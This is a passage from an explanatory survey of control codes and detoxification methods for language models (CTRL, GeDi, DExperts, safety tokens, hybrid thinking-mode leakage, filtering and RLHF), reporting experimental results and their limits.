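The token can therefore lower an ideal model's loss by at most about 0.098 nats per document. Liu and colleagues counted an average of 420 tokens per document in a similar collection of clean documents. At that length, the reduction is about 0.0002 nats per token. GPT-2's perplexity of 18 corresponds to a loss of 2.9 nats per token, so learning what the labels mean would lower the loss by less than 0.01%.

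Most of that small reduction in loss comes from the toxic token, which is rare but can reduce the loss by up to 3.9 nats on each document that carries it. The non-toxic token can reduce it by at most 0.02 nats per document. A model that ignored the non-toxic token would have almost the same training loss, yet Gehman and colleagues used this token to steer the output. They don't report what the model wrote under the toxic token. If that text had been much more toxic, it would have shown that the model had learned the distinction and that the problem lay in what "non-toxic" covered.

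With equal numbers of toxic and clean documents, the ceiling would have been 0.69 nats per document, seven times as high. The team had such a balanced set and used it to learn the adjusted word scores. That method ignores context, so it is much cruder than a control token in a transformer, but it reduced toxicity more. The balanced data may be part of the reason, although the team also increased the strength of the adjustments.

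The test did follow CTRL's recipe of labelling data as they come, and a developer who did the same with ordinary web text could expect a similar result. It is good evidence that asking for the majority class achieves little, but weak evidence about toxicity codes in general, since the clean-text model had an advantage unrelated to the absence of a token. A fairer test would mark the cleanest 2% of documents with their own token, train the model on enough of them, and generate text under that token.

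### The same prompts with an anti-code

In 2021, Liu and colleagues tested DExperts on 10,000 of the non-toxic prompts, with the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 as the large model. They compared it with GeDi and with new runs of the clean-text training and PPLM, but did not test a model conditioned on a toxicity token. The last column of the table shows the output's perplexity under a larger GPT-2, where lower values suggest more fluent text.

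| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided GPT-2 | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 51.8% | 32.6 |
| Expert alone | 0.485 | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| Trained on clean text | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| Anti-expert alone | 0.352 | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 |

PPLM, the best method in 2020, now had almost no effect. This time, like the other methods, it generated 25 continuations per prompt and chose its tokens from the same kind of set. Liu and colleagues also had to retrain its classifier for the larger model, so sampling was not the only change. Still, the contrast strengthens the suspicion that much of PPLM's earlier lead came from how it was sampled.

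The two rows for single models are relevant to the non-toxic token. In the row "Expert alone", the expert writes the text itself. Like the token model, it had learned what the common, harmless class looks like, and this helped only a little. Steering with only the anti-expert worked much better, as the calculation would suggest, because nearly all the information is in the toxic class when toxic text is rare. The comparison is imperfect because the expert also learned the style of online comments, which may be more heated than that of web pages.

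DExperts worked just as well on the smallest GPT-3 model that OpenAI offered, lowering its expected maximum toxicity from 0.525 to 0.293. Training on only about 650 toxic comments was enough to bring GPT-2's toxicity down to roughly GeDi's level.

Human judges saw a smaller improvement. When they compared one continuation from DExperts with one from unguided GPT-2, they picked DExperts as less toxic only 10 percentage points more often than they picked GPT-2. The two results are compatible because most single continuations are harmless with or without guidance, so random pairs will often tie. The automatic measure uses only the most toxic of 25 continuations.

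In 2020, Krause and colleagues had human judges rate GeDi's output on harder prompts. They took the openings of comments that people had labelled toxic and kept those for which a classifier was less sure of the label. They wanted openings that might lead to an aggressive continuation without being openly abusive. The judges rated 100 texts per model for toxicity, from 1 (not toxic) to 3 (toxic), and for writing quality, from 1 to 4.

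| Model | Toxicity | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 1.45 | 3.23 |
| With a guide trained on the mixed loss | 1.17 | 3.44 |
| With a guide trained only to predict the next token | 1.13 | 3.25 |

An average of 1.45 means that between 23% and 45% of the texts were at least mildly toxic, depending on how many received a 2 and how many a 3. For the two guided versions, whose writing was no worse, the ranges are 9% to 17% and 7% to 13%.

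The guide in the last row is an ordinary class-conditional model, trained in the same way as CTRL. Unlike the token model, it was trained on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, and the program used both of its codes. Its success shows that a model can learn a usable toxicity code from the next-token loss. But Krause and colleagues amplified the difference between the codes with an exponent of 30. They didn't test text sampled directly from the guide under its non-toxic code, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the balanced data and how much from contrasting the two codes.

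### Gender tokens in dialogue

Chatbot developers were trying similar tokens at about the same time. *Queens are Powerful too* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2019) used dialogues that crowd workers had written for LIGHT, a fantasy game. The game had 1.6 times as many male characters as female, and 73% of the gendered words in its dialogues were male.

A model trained on these dialogues exaggerated the imbalance. Even when all the gendered words in the human reply were female, nearly 78% of those in the model's replies were male. In one exchange, a character introduced herself as Abigail, and the model repeated her name and then claimed to be the king.

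Dinan and colleagues used lists of gendered words to sort the replies into four bins, and added a token for the bin to the end of the model's input. In the test data, 61% of replies had no gendered words, 27% had only male ones, 8% had only female ones and 5% had both. These shares give an entropy of about 1.0 nats per reply, which is the most information the token could add. The conversation so far already provides some of that information, but the maximum is still ten times as high as for the toxicity token, and it applies to a short reply instead of a whole document. A gender token was therefore much more useful for the model to learn.

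The paper's best model combined the tokens with two sets of added dialogues. The first consisted of copies of the existing dialogues with the gendered words swapped, so that "king" became "queen". The second consisted of 507 new dialogues, most of them about female characters, by writers who had been asked to avoid stereotypes. None of this model's 20 most frequent words was gendered when it was given the token for "no gendered words", while the list included "queen", "she" and "woman" with the token for "only female words". Overlap with the human replies varied little between tokens.

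Human judges found it harder to guess the speaker's gender from the combined model's replies than from the original model's, and found both sets of replies equally engaging. A classifier marked 10.4% of the combined model's replies as offensive, compared with 14.3% for the original model and 13.0% for the human replies. All three measures together produced that drop. The paper's charts show that the tokens alone also brought the share of male words closer to the share in human replies.

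A word list makes a clear label, but it limits what the token can control. The lists didn't include "hag" or "wench", which are common in LIGHT. A reply can also be sexist without containing any gendered words, and the token wouldn't prevent that.

### Safe and unsafe replies

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, applied the method to safety in a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. A classifier labelled each reply in the training data as safe or unsafe, and the team added the matching token to the end of the conversation before it. When the chatbot was in use, it always received the "safe" token. The team also tested how safe the replies were in different styles, using other versions with either the four gender bins or tokens for 215 styles, from "calm" and "cheerful" to "hostile" and "cruel".

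An alternative was to remove unsafe text from the training data, much as Gehman and colleagues had done for their clean-text model. Xu and colleagues objected that people are often rude to chatbots, and a model trained without insults hasn't learned how to answer them. It may repeat the insult, since such models tend to copy their input. Control tokens avoid this problem because the unsafe text stays in the training data with a label on it.

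However, a token only describes the reply someone wrote. If most people on Reddit answered insults with insults, the training data would contain few examples of a good response. Xu and colleagues therefore also tried replacing the reply with a harmless one, such as an offer to talk about paddleboarding, wherever the classifier flagged either the reply or the message before it. They called this "baking in" safety. The resulting model needed neither a token nor a classifier after training, and they reported that it was safer than existing generative models and still engaging to talk to.

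Xu and colleagues summarised Gehman and colleagues' experiment as showing that fine-tuning on non-toxic data works better than control, but didn't mention the difference in the documents. They also cited dialogue experiments by Smith and colleagues in which PPLM did not necessarily do better than tokens added in training. This and PPLM's poor result in 2021 suggest that the ranking of the methods depended heavily on how each team set them up.

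### Bias under three of CTRL's codes

Changing the control code for a text's source can also change how a model writes about different groups of people. *BOLD* (Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) measured this with 23,679 prompts, each made of the first six to nine words of a Wikipedia sentence about professions, religions, political ideologies, or people of different genders and races. CTRL completed them under `Wikipedia`, under `Opinion` (the code for r/changemyview), and under its code for r/showerthoughts, a forum for passing thoughts.

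Fewer than 0.5% of the texts counted as toxic, far too few to compare the codes on toxicity in detail. The codes differed more on the other measures, which included the ratio of male to female texts among completions about professions. They also included regard, a classifier's judgement of whether a text presents a person positively or negatively.

| Source of the text | Male texts per female text, professions | Negative regard, African Americans | Negative regard, European Americans |
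|---|---|---|---|
| Original Wikipedia sentences | 2.29 | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| CTRL, `Wikipedia` | 2.94 | 25.0% | 25.1% |
| CTRL, `Opinion` | 1.85 | 34.1% | 33.2% |
| CTRL, r/showerthoughts | 2.15 | 32.0% | 31.8% |
| GPT-2 | 3.18 | 30.6% | 30.3% |

Switching from `Wikipedia` to `Opinion` made CTRL's texts about both racial groups more negative by 8 or 9 percentage points, but the gap between the groups stayed below one point under all three codes.

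The `Wikipedia` code, which had the mildest tone, produced the strongest gender imbalance. Under it, CTRL wrote almost three male texts about professions for every female one, a higher ratio than in the original Wikipedia sentences or under either forum's code. The ratios are averages across very different fields, and under all three codes, texts about science and technology were mostly male while texts about healthcare were mostly female. Only 6.6% of the texts about professions, across all sources, were clearly male or female, so the ratios are based on a small part of the output.

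For religion, the code did affect the gap between groups. Dhamala and colleagues used the emotional associations of words to estimate how many texts expressed fear. With the `Wikipedia` code, the share was 3.2 percentage points higher for prompts about Islam than for prompts about Christianity. The difference was 4.6 points with `Opinion` and 6.2 with the code for r/showerthoughts. In the original Wikipedia sentences, the share was 0.4 points higher for Christianity. The seven religious groups had only 639 prompts in total, so these differences are much less certain than those for race.

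## What leaked between classes

A user who switched CTRL from the `Wikipedia` code to `Opinion` asked only for a different kind of source, but the new code also changed the balance between men and women in the text and made the tone more negative. This is an example of leakage, in which a code adds unrequested features to the requested class, or features of one class appear under another class's code.

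Leakage has at least four causes. A code stands for everything its training texts have in common, including things the user doesn't want. A prompt can suggest a different kind of text than the code does. The attribute developers label may be correlated with attributes they didn't label. And the classes usually share one network's weights, so training on one class can change the output for another.

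### A code brings its whole source

Krause and colleagues tested whether models that had learned a positive or negative tone from one kind of text could apply it to another. They had 13 models continue the openings of 50 book chapters, each opening at least 150 characters long. One model was the unguided 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. The other 12 came from six systems, each steered once towards a positive tone and once towards a negative one.

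CTRL received its `Reviews` code followed by a rating of 5.0 or 1.0. Two class-conditional models, fine-tuned on film reviews, generated text directly from their own codes. Both also served as GeDi guides for GPT-2, and PPLM was the sixth system. Annotators rated each text from 1 to 5 for positivity and for how much it resembled a book, and noted whether it read like a film review or an Amazon review. Each text received two annotations.

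In each pair of figures, the first is for the positive setting and the second for the negative one.

| System | Positivity | Resemblance to a book | Read as a film review | Read as an Amazon review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided GPT-2 | 3.18 | 4.18 | 3% | 8% |
| CTRL | 2.86 / 2.90 | 3.81 / 3.64 | 10% / 4% | 29% / 32% |
| Film-review model, next-token loss | 3.13 / 2.50 | 2.86 / 2.84 | 55% / 63% | 9% / 8% |
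| Film-review model, mixed loss | 3.36 / 2.15 | 2.92 / 2.68 | 61% / 65% | 11% / 8% |
| PPLM | 3.53 / 2.62 | 4.14 / 3.96 | 3% / 2% | 3% / 5% |
| GeDi, next-token loss | 3.85 / 1.85 | 4.11 / 3.62 | 2% / 16% | 9% / 7% |
| GeDi, mixed loss | 3.65 / 1.98 | 4.19 / 4.02 | 2% / 7% | 1% / 8% |

Texts generated with CTRL's five-star code were no more positive than those generated with its one-star code. But about three in ten of the five-star texts read like Amazon reviews, the source the code was trained on, far more than for unguided GPT-2. CTRL had learned what five stars mean for a product review, but its training did little to connect star ratings with the mood of a novel, so the rating probably had no effect on sentiment when the text continued as a story.

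Krause and colleagues also combined CTRL's `Books` code with a rating. The positive and negative versions were usually identical for several sentences, and the rating had no noticeable effect on tone.

The film-review models controlled tone better, but more than half of their texts turned into film reviews. The codes are only part of the cause, because both models were fine-tuned entirely on film reviews and had no code for any other kind of text.

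Using the same models as guides removed most of the leakage. With positive steering, only 2% of the texts read like film reviews, about the same as for unguided GPT-2. Control of tone also improved. For the model trained only to predict the next token, the gap in positivity between the two codes grew from 0.63 to 2.00 points.

Some leakage remained with negative steering, especially from the guide trained with the next-token loss. One of its texts began with two visitors sitting down at a desk, turned into a long complaint about revolting food, and ended with a date, a rating of 0 and a note about which volume the review covered. Contrasting the codes would not cancel review phrases that are more typical of negative reviews than of positive ones. GPT-2 may also have contributed, since a long series of complaints looks like a review and GPT-2 would tend to continue it as one.

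The mixed loss reduced the share of film reviews from 16% to 7%, though with only 50 texts per setting, much of that difference could be due to chance. The share was over 60% when the models wrote the text themselves, and chance could not explain the drop when they guided GPT-2 instead.

A developer who wants a tone code that works in novels could label positive and negative text from many sources, including novels. The code would then no longer always appear with the review format.

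### When the prompt outweighs the code

CTRL's `Wikipedia` code, which stands for encyclopedia articles with little abuse in them, kept abuse out of the output to some extent when the model started from the code alone. Gehman and colleagues generated 10,000 texts without a prompt from each of five models, counting CTRL under `Wikipedia` and CTRL under `Links` as separate models. They repeatedly drew samples from these texts and recorded the highest toxicity score in each sample. In samples of 100 texts by GPT-2, the highest score averaged 0.65. CTRL's scores under `Wikipedia` were clearly lower than those of the other four models, but the highest score in 100 texts could still be over 0.5.

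With a prompt, most of the advantage of `Wikipedia` over `Links` disappeared. CTRL's expected maximum toxicity was 0.49 under `Wikipedia` and 0.52 under `Links` on non-toxic prompts, and 0.71 and 0.73 on toxic ones. At least one of 25 continuations was toxic for 44% of the non-toxic prompts under `Wikipedia` and 50% under `Links`. If all these prompts were equally risky, a single continuation would have a 2.3% chance of being toxic under `Wikipedia` and a 2.7% chance under `Links`, so the small difference is not just a result of taking the worst of 25 texts.

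Gehman and colleagues found this surprising because, they wrote, the Wikipedia version "was trained on just Wikipedia". But it was the full CTRL model with a different code in front of the prompt, so it could still continue an abusive text if the prompt looked like the start of one.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a prompt can have so much influence. Suppose that 10% of all training texts are of a toxic type, but only 2% of those under a certain code. Call this type $z$, all other text $\bar z$, the code $c$ and the prompt $x$. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the text is of the toxic type are

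$$\frac{p(z\mid x,c)}{p(\bar z\mid x,c)}=\frac{p(x\mid z,c)}{p(x\mid \bar z,c)}\times\frac{p(z\mid c)}{p(\bar z\mid c)}$$

The first factor on the right measures how strongly the prompt indicates toxic text, and the second depends only on the code. For simplicity, we can assume the prompt is equally strong evidence with and without the code. If it is 50 times as likely to occur in toxic text as in other text, the odds of toxic text under the code are 50 × 0.02/0.98, or about 1.02 to 1, a probability of 51%. Without the code, the odds are 50 × 0.10/0.90, or about 5.6 to 1, a probability of 85%.

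| How much likelier the prompt is in toxic text | Probability of toxic type, with code | Probability without code | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 2% | 10% | 5.0 |
| 5 times | 9% | 36% | 3.9 |
| 50 times | 51% | 85% | 1.7 |
| 500 times | 91% | 98% | 1.1 |

In every row, the code divides the odds of toxic text by 5.4. But when the prompt has already made toxic text very likely, that reduction barely changes the probability.

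A prompt can be 50 times as likely in toxic text without containing an insult. The prompts in this test averaged about 12 tokens, and if each of 12 tokens is 1.4 times as likely in toxic text, the whole prompt is about 57 times as likely. All the prompts also came from OpenWebText, which the `Links` code stands for, so their style was evidence against Wikipedia.

A code for the attribute itself should be harder to override. If the training texts under a "non-toxic" code never included toxic text, no prompt could raise the probability of toxic text above zero. In practice, labels contain mistakes. If just 1% of the texts under the code were toxic, a prompt that is 50 times as likely to appear in toxic text as in non-toxic text would raise the probability to 34%. These figures assume an ideal model, and a real one may follow either the code or the prompt when they conflict.

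Castillo and colleagues try to make a model follow its control signal even when the text conflicts with it. Their model receives the signal through a separate channel that the text can't change. They also splice together passages in the training documents so that the preceding text is a less reliable guide to what comes next, which teaches the model to rely more on the signal. In their tests, this steering generally held up better than ordinary prompts when an attacker added text meant to undo it. The splicing may be important to this result, because a model can still use the preceding text to predict what comes next even when the signal arrives separately.

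### Attributes that travel together

A code can also steer the output toward a second attribute that happens to be common in the texts with that label. Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of reviews of restaurants and other businesses. If 90% of the restaurant reviews are positive and 90% of the others are negative, then 90% of all positive reviews are about restaurants. A model that has learned this collection correctly will mostly write about restaurants when given the code for positive reviews.

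Hu and Li (2022), in *A Causal Lens for Controllable Text Generation*, describe this as confounding. A confounder is a variable that is related to both the attribute a user sets and the text that comes out. If $a$ is the attribute and $z$ the confounder, an ordinary class-conditional model learns

$$p(x\mid a)=\sum_z p(x\mid a,z)\,p(z\mid a)$$

The last factor contains the unwanted link, since it gives the share of restaurant reviews among the positive ones. Hu and Li argue that users want a different distribution:

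$$p(x\mid do(a))=\sum_z p(x\mid a,z)\,p(z)$$

Here $do(a)$ means setting the attribute independently of everything else, as in a randomised experiment. In the example, half of the positive texts would then be about restaurants, the same share as in the whole collection.

Hu and Li tested this on two datasets. The first had 510,000 Yelp reviews, selected to produce the 90% correlation in the example. The second had 43,000 online biographies, with gender as the attribute to control and occupation as the confounder. One group of occupations included nurses, dietitians and paralegals, and the other included rappers, DJs and surgeons. Gender matched the occupation group in 95% of the biographies. Hu and Li kept the confounder labels on only a small part of each dataset, because developers rarely have such labels for all their data.

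A causal model built on the smallest GPT-2 infers the confounder from the text as a list of numbers, without needing a label for every example. To generate new text, it draws these numbers from their overall distribution, regardless of the requested attribute. The model was also trained to rewrite texts to have the opposite attribute while keeping the inferred confounder the same.

The table shows how often classifiers found the requested attribute, and how often the confounder matched it in the same way as in the skewed data. A match rate of 50% means no correlation.

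| Model | Reviews: requested sentiment | Reviews: matching subject | Biographies: requested gender | Biographies: matching occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditional model | 79.1% | 78.7% | 95.5% | 84.7% |
| With confounder labels added | 80.3% | 78.9% | 93.3% | 72.3% |
| GeDi | 80.9% | 74.3% | 86.0% | 75.2% |
| Causal model | 96.3% | 59.8% | 99.2% | 62.4% |

If the classifier's mistakes are evenly spread, the ordinary model learned essentially all of the 90% correlation in the reviews. Its measured match was lower because the classifier, which identified the subject, was right only 85% of the time on real reviews, so a 90% match would show up as 78%. The same correction puts the causal model's match at about 64%, so some of the correlation remained there too.

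Adding confounder labels, the obvious remedy, had no effect on the reviews. The labels may have been too unreliable, because a classifier trained on the small labelled part of the data had to supply nearly all of them. GeDi's result is weak evidence of how it performs in its usual form, because Hu and Li used its guide to adjust for the confounder, on top of a model already conditioned on the attribute.

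Rewarding a model for satisfying a biased classifier can make the model more biased. When Hu and Li dropped the training objectives that kept the confounder the same, they still trained their model to satisfy a sentiment classifier trained on the skewed reviews. The measured match rose to 89.2%, well above the ordinary model's.

The full causal model wrote less fluent biographies than the conditional model with confounder labels added. Its perplexity was 32, compared with 18.5, but human raters saw a smaller difference, scoring its fluency at 4.25 out of 5 and the conditional model's at 4.43. Another drawback of the causal model is that someone has to name the confounder and label examples of it in advance.

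Toxicity labels have confounders, including dialect. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (a different team from the one that built the safer chatbots) studied this in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), using four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic: training it further on non-toxic comments, steering it with PPLM, steering it with GeDi, and generating ten texts and keeping the one a classifier rated least toxic.

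They first measured how well the modified models predicted harmless tweets. Some tweets were in African American English, some were versions of those tweets in what the paper calls White-aligned English, and others mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". All the methods that change the model's predictions made the tweets harder to predict, but they disproportionately affected tweets in African American English and tweets with identity terms. With PPLM, perplexity rose 2.1-fold on the White-aligned tweets and 4.3-fold on those that mentioned minorities.

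Stronger steering widened the gap. Unguided GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. With strong GeDi guidance, the ratio approached 400. A few tokens to which the guide gives almost no probability can raise perplexity enormously, so this ratio doesn't mean that the generated text is hundreds of times worse. At GeDi's default exponent of 30, perplexity became nearly infinite, so the team used 0.3 for its main comparison.

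Under GeDi's formula, strong guidance can almost ban a word because of a slight association in the labels. A harmless word might be 1.5 times as likely under the toxic code as under the non-toxic one, perhaps because many insults mention the group it names. At the start of a text, with equally common classes and a scale of 1, its probability of being non-toxic is 0.4, compared with 0.5 for a neutral word. An exponent of 1 makes the word 20% less likely relative to the neutral one, while an exponent of 30 makes it about 800 times less likely.

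People also noticed the difference in the generated text. Xu and colleagues took the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect and had the models write 30 more tokens. Three crowdworkers compared each result with one from ordinary GPT-2. All the methods reduced toxicity, but writing quality was consistently lower after prompts in African American English. The crowdworkers preferred GeDi's texts for staying on topic only half as often after these prompts as after White-aligned ones.

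The paper identifies two sources of the bias in the labels. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for rudeness. Many toxic comments are also about minorities, so words for these groups are more common in toxic text even when every label is correct. Training annotators better would help only with the first problem. For the second problem, developers would need more harmless text about these groups, or a method such as Hu and Li's that separates toxicity from topic.

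Automatic toxicity scores, the usual measure of success, can hide this harm. Gehman and colleagues point out that automatic detectors also tend to overrate the toxicity of harmless statements such as "I'm a gay man". A model that avoids such statements will therefore get a better score even if it writes just as many insults. Users may have to change how they write or find that the system won't discuss their identity. Xu and colleagues give the example of Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could talk about Christianity but not Islam.

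They expected class-conditional models such as CTRL to show the same bias but did not test one. The expectation is reasonable, because a model trained with a prepended toxicity code would learn from the same labels. But the effect would probably be weaker than with GeDi, because there would be no exponent to magnify small differences.

### Modes that share weights

Leakage between classes has become a practical problem again with hybrid reasoning models, which have two modes. In thinking mode, the model writes out a long chain of reasoning before its answer. In no-think mode, it should answer directly, which is faster and cheaper. The user usually chooses the mode with a short tag in the prompt. These tags work as control codes because developers train the model on examples of both modes with the matching tags.

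The tags have a large effect, but the separation is incomplete. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-8B, a hybrid model, on 500 maths problems. Its answers averaged 4,384 tokens with thinking and 958 without. Words such as "wait" and "hmm", which often mark a model reconsidering its work, appeared 83,703 times in thinking mode and 646 times in no-think mode. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model without a thinking mode, averaged 703 tokens and never used these words.

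Wang and colleagues also had another language model judge the no-think answers of three Qwen3 models. It found reasoning outside the space reserved for it in 92% to 100% of them. This figure probably overstates the leakage, because the paper's example prompt includes an instruction to reason step by step, so the user had requested some of the visible reasoning. The researchers also don't report the judge's results for the older model.

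A better test compares models with the same starting point. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a Qwen2.5 model on 80,000 examples each. One copy was trained only on reasoning examples, one only on direct answers, and one on a five-to-four mixture of the two. The table shows the results on the same kind of maths problems.

| Training data | Mode tested | Correct | Average tokens | Words such as "wait" |
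|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Thinking | 86.7% | 4,341 | 99,149 |
| Mixed | Thinking | 86.1% | 4,539 | 105,655 |
| Mixed | No-think | 77.4% | 2,971 | 64,622 |
| Direct answers only | No-think | 53.1% | 430 | 0 |

Leakage went almost entirely from thinking mode into no-think mode. Adding reasoning examples made no-think answers seven times as long, while adding direct answers hardly changed thinking mode. The mixed model also trained on less than half as many direct answers as the direct-only model, which probably made the leakage worse. But on a set of harder competition problems, the same mixed model averaged only 854 tokens in no-think mode and used one such word. Since the model was the same, the size of the leak must depend on more than the training mixture, though the paper does not explain the difference.

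The leaked reasoning raised the share of correct answers from 53% to 77%, but it also slowed responses for users who had chosen no-think mode to save time.

The imbalance may be partly because reasoning examples are much longer. If the training examples were about as long as the outputs in the table, reasoning would make up about 93% of the tokens in the mixture. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that reasoning examples dominate training and interfere with learning to answer briefly, although they have not tested this directly. The text itself may also contribute, because once an answer contains "Wait", it resembles the reasoning examples, and this resemblance can outweigh the tag just as a prompt can outweigh a code.

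Four changes to training reduced the leakage:

- **More examples.** With 140,000 examples, no-think answers shortened to 776 tokens, compared with 609 for the original model before this training.
- **Different questions for the two modes.** This gave shorter no-think answers than pairing both kinds of answer with the same question, and accuracy stayed within about one percentage point. The result is unexpected, because in paired data only the tag indicates which kind of answer should follow. But unpaired data also cover more questions for the same number of examples, which may matter more.
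- **A larger share of direct answers.** A moderate increase shortened no-think answers and left accuracy largely unchanged.
- **Reasoning first, then both modes.** With 20,000 examples, training in two phases reduced the average no-think answer from 2,214 tokens to 870.

Combining these changes reduced the average no-think answer from 1,085 tokens to 585, and occurrences of "wait" and similar words from 5,917 to 522. Accuracy stayed about the same in both modes. Developers can remove much of the leakage by choosing the data and its order more carefully, without changing the network.

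*Path-Lock Expert* (2026) changes the network instead. It attributes the leakage to the feed-forward layers, the small networks that follow each attention step, because both modes normally share them. Its design gives each mode its own feed-forward layers and shares the rest of the model, including attention. In tests on maths and science problems, no-think answers became shorter and more accurate and contained far less reasoning, while thinking mode remained strong. The paper presents this as a way to make no-think mode more useful and does not claim to solve the problem in general.

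Two well-separated modes can drift together if developers later train only one of them. *Thinking Leakage* (Liu and Honavar, 2026) studied three hybrid models after further training in no-think mode alone. The study averaged each original model's internal states separately for each mode and used the difference between the two averages as a direction from no-think to thinking. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, the no-think state of Qwen3-8B had moved by 53% of the original gap at one checkpoint and 66% at a later one, mostly towards thinking. The thinking state had moved by 6% and 10%.

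Liu and Honavar tested whether this shift caused the better scores by changing the internal states directly. Adding the direction to the original models, without further training, reproduced 92% to 110% of the best trained version's improvement on competition maths. They then removed the shift from nine trained versions that had improved while moving towards thinking. This took away 42% to 79% of the improvement, with an average of 54.5%. Changes along a random direction had almost no effect. Training had moved two other versions away from thinking and lowered their accuracy, and reversing that shift raised their accuracy again.

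Much of the apparent improvement in direct answering was therefore reasoning that the model could already do in its other mode. The rest may be new skill, or reasoning that a single direction doesn't capture. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments on weights, internal states and individual attention heads. It recommends that evaluations distinguish abilities that training has added from existing ones that it has only made easier to use. This also means that later training can change what a control code does, even if that training never uses the other codes.

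## Why safety work first took other routes, 2020 to 2022

In 2020, the toxicity token had little effect on GPT-2's output, and developers soon had other methods with large effects. By early 2022, researchers at DeepMind had reduced toxic output by filtering, and researchers at OpenAI had changed GPT-3's behaviour with a few dozen written answers and then with human feedback. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), a paper on the values in GPT-3's output, sorts the research on toxic output into content filters, better selection of training data, and fine-tuning, but doesn't list control codes.

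*Ontology-Driven Control of Conversational Agents with a Use-Case for Job Interview Practice* (Gendron, Guibon and d'Aquin, 2026) describes a switch in research from relying only on control codes to other approaches, such as making models follow instructions, but doesn't explain it. Papers from the time give a few reasons, and any others are guesses. This evidence doesn't show that the laboratories rejected control codes, and OpenAI's researchers suggested combining them with human feedback.

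### Filtering what goes in and what comes out

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested filtering at DeepMind on models with 1.4 billion parameters, in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They scored about 365 million web documents for toxicity with Perspective API, the detector that Gehman and colleagues had used, and trained new models on the documents that scored below a threshold. The mildest threshold, 0.2, kept 85% of the documents, and the strictest, 0.05, kept 22%.

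They also filtered the output. The program generated a continuation, scored it for toxicity with a separate classifier, and tried again if the score was above 0.01. After four failed attempts, it returned the least toxic one. The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

| Method | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 44% | 87% |
| PPLM | 25% | 76% |
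| Strictest data filter | 17% | 41% |
| Output filter | 5% | 31% |
| Strictest data filter and output filter | 1% | 8% |

Welbl and colleagues included only one steering method, PPLM, in their comparison, and did not test a control code. They note that PPLM had been the strongest of its kind in Gehman and colleagues' tests. Early rankings like that one probably influenced which methods later teams tried.

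Filtering the data made the model worse at predicting text. With the strictest filter, it had about the same loss as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. Loss rose by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic. The model also became slightly less useful for recognising abuse. The F1 of a toxicity classifier trained on its internal states fell from 0.78 to 0.73.

The filters also reproduced the detector's mistakes. Of the strictly filtered model's outputs that still scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Human annotators judged most of the highest-scoring outputs that remained after strong filtering to be harmless.

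An output filter can do this kind of damage without much effect on the loss. Suppose the filter lets any given text through with a probability of at least $\epsilon$. Welbl and colleagues prove that its effect on a document of $n$ tokens is then limited:

$$\text{increase in loss per token}\le\frac{-\ln\epsilon}{n}$$

For a document of 420 tokens and an $\epsilon$ of 1%, the limit is 0.011 nats. A filter could therefore reject 99% of texts about women while barely changing the average loss. The toxicity token had little influence on training for much the same reason.

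### Eighty written answers

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) at OpenAI wrote down how GPT-3 should respond on eight kinds of sensitive topic. On beauty, for example, it should treat attractiveness as subjective. They then fine-tuned the model on 80 questions with answers by a professional writer, so they did not need a detector to label their training data. Seventy questions covered broad subjects such as science and government policy, and ten targeted topics on which the model had done badly. No answer was longer than 340 words, and the whole set came to less than 30,000 words.

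The method worked on models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Human judges, who didn't know which model had written an answer, rated how well it matched the written positions. The fine-tuned models scored significantly higher than the originals, and the benefit grew with model size. Toxicity scores fell too, and the largest model stayed within 1% of its original accuracy on most tests of general ability. Fine-tuning on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia reduced toxicity less, so the effect didn't come from well-written text alone.

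All the test questions were on the same sensitive topics, so the results are limited evidence of how the models behaved on other topics. Several of the smaller fine-tuned models still linked Muslims with terrorism.

### Instructions and human feedback

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 to do what users asked. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. The team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The three stages used about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts.

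The contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3. Training the largest InstructGPT on the example answers and then with reinforcement learning took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. A developer could therefore change a finished model's behaviour with less than 2% of the computation used to train it.

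Human feedback had a smaller effect on toxicity. When the prompt asked for respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 with the same request. Without the request, the advantage disappeared. When Ouyang and colleagues asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. Human feedback had made the model respond more strongly to a description of the wanted text, and a control code serves as such a description.

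Ouyang and colleagues list safety tokens among earlier ways of making models less harmful, and don't criticise them. In their discussion of open questions, they call combining human feedback with other steering methods, such as control codes, "a promising future path". They also suggest training models that can be conditioned on the preferences of particular groups, because no single model can satisfy everyone. A label for each group would be one way to do this.

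### Reasons the researchers gave

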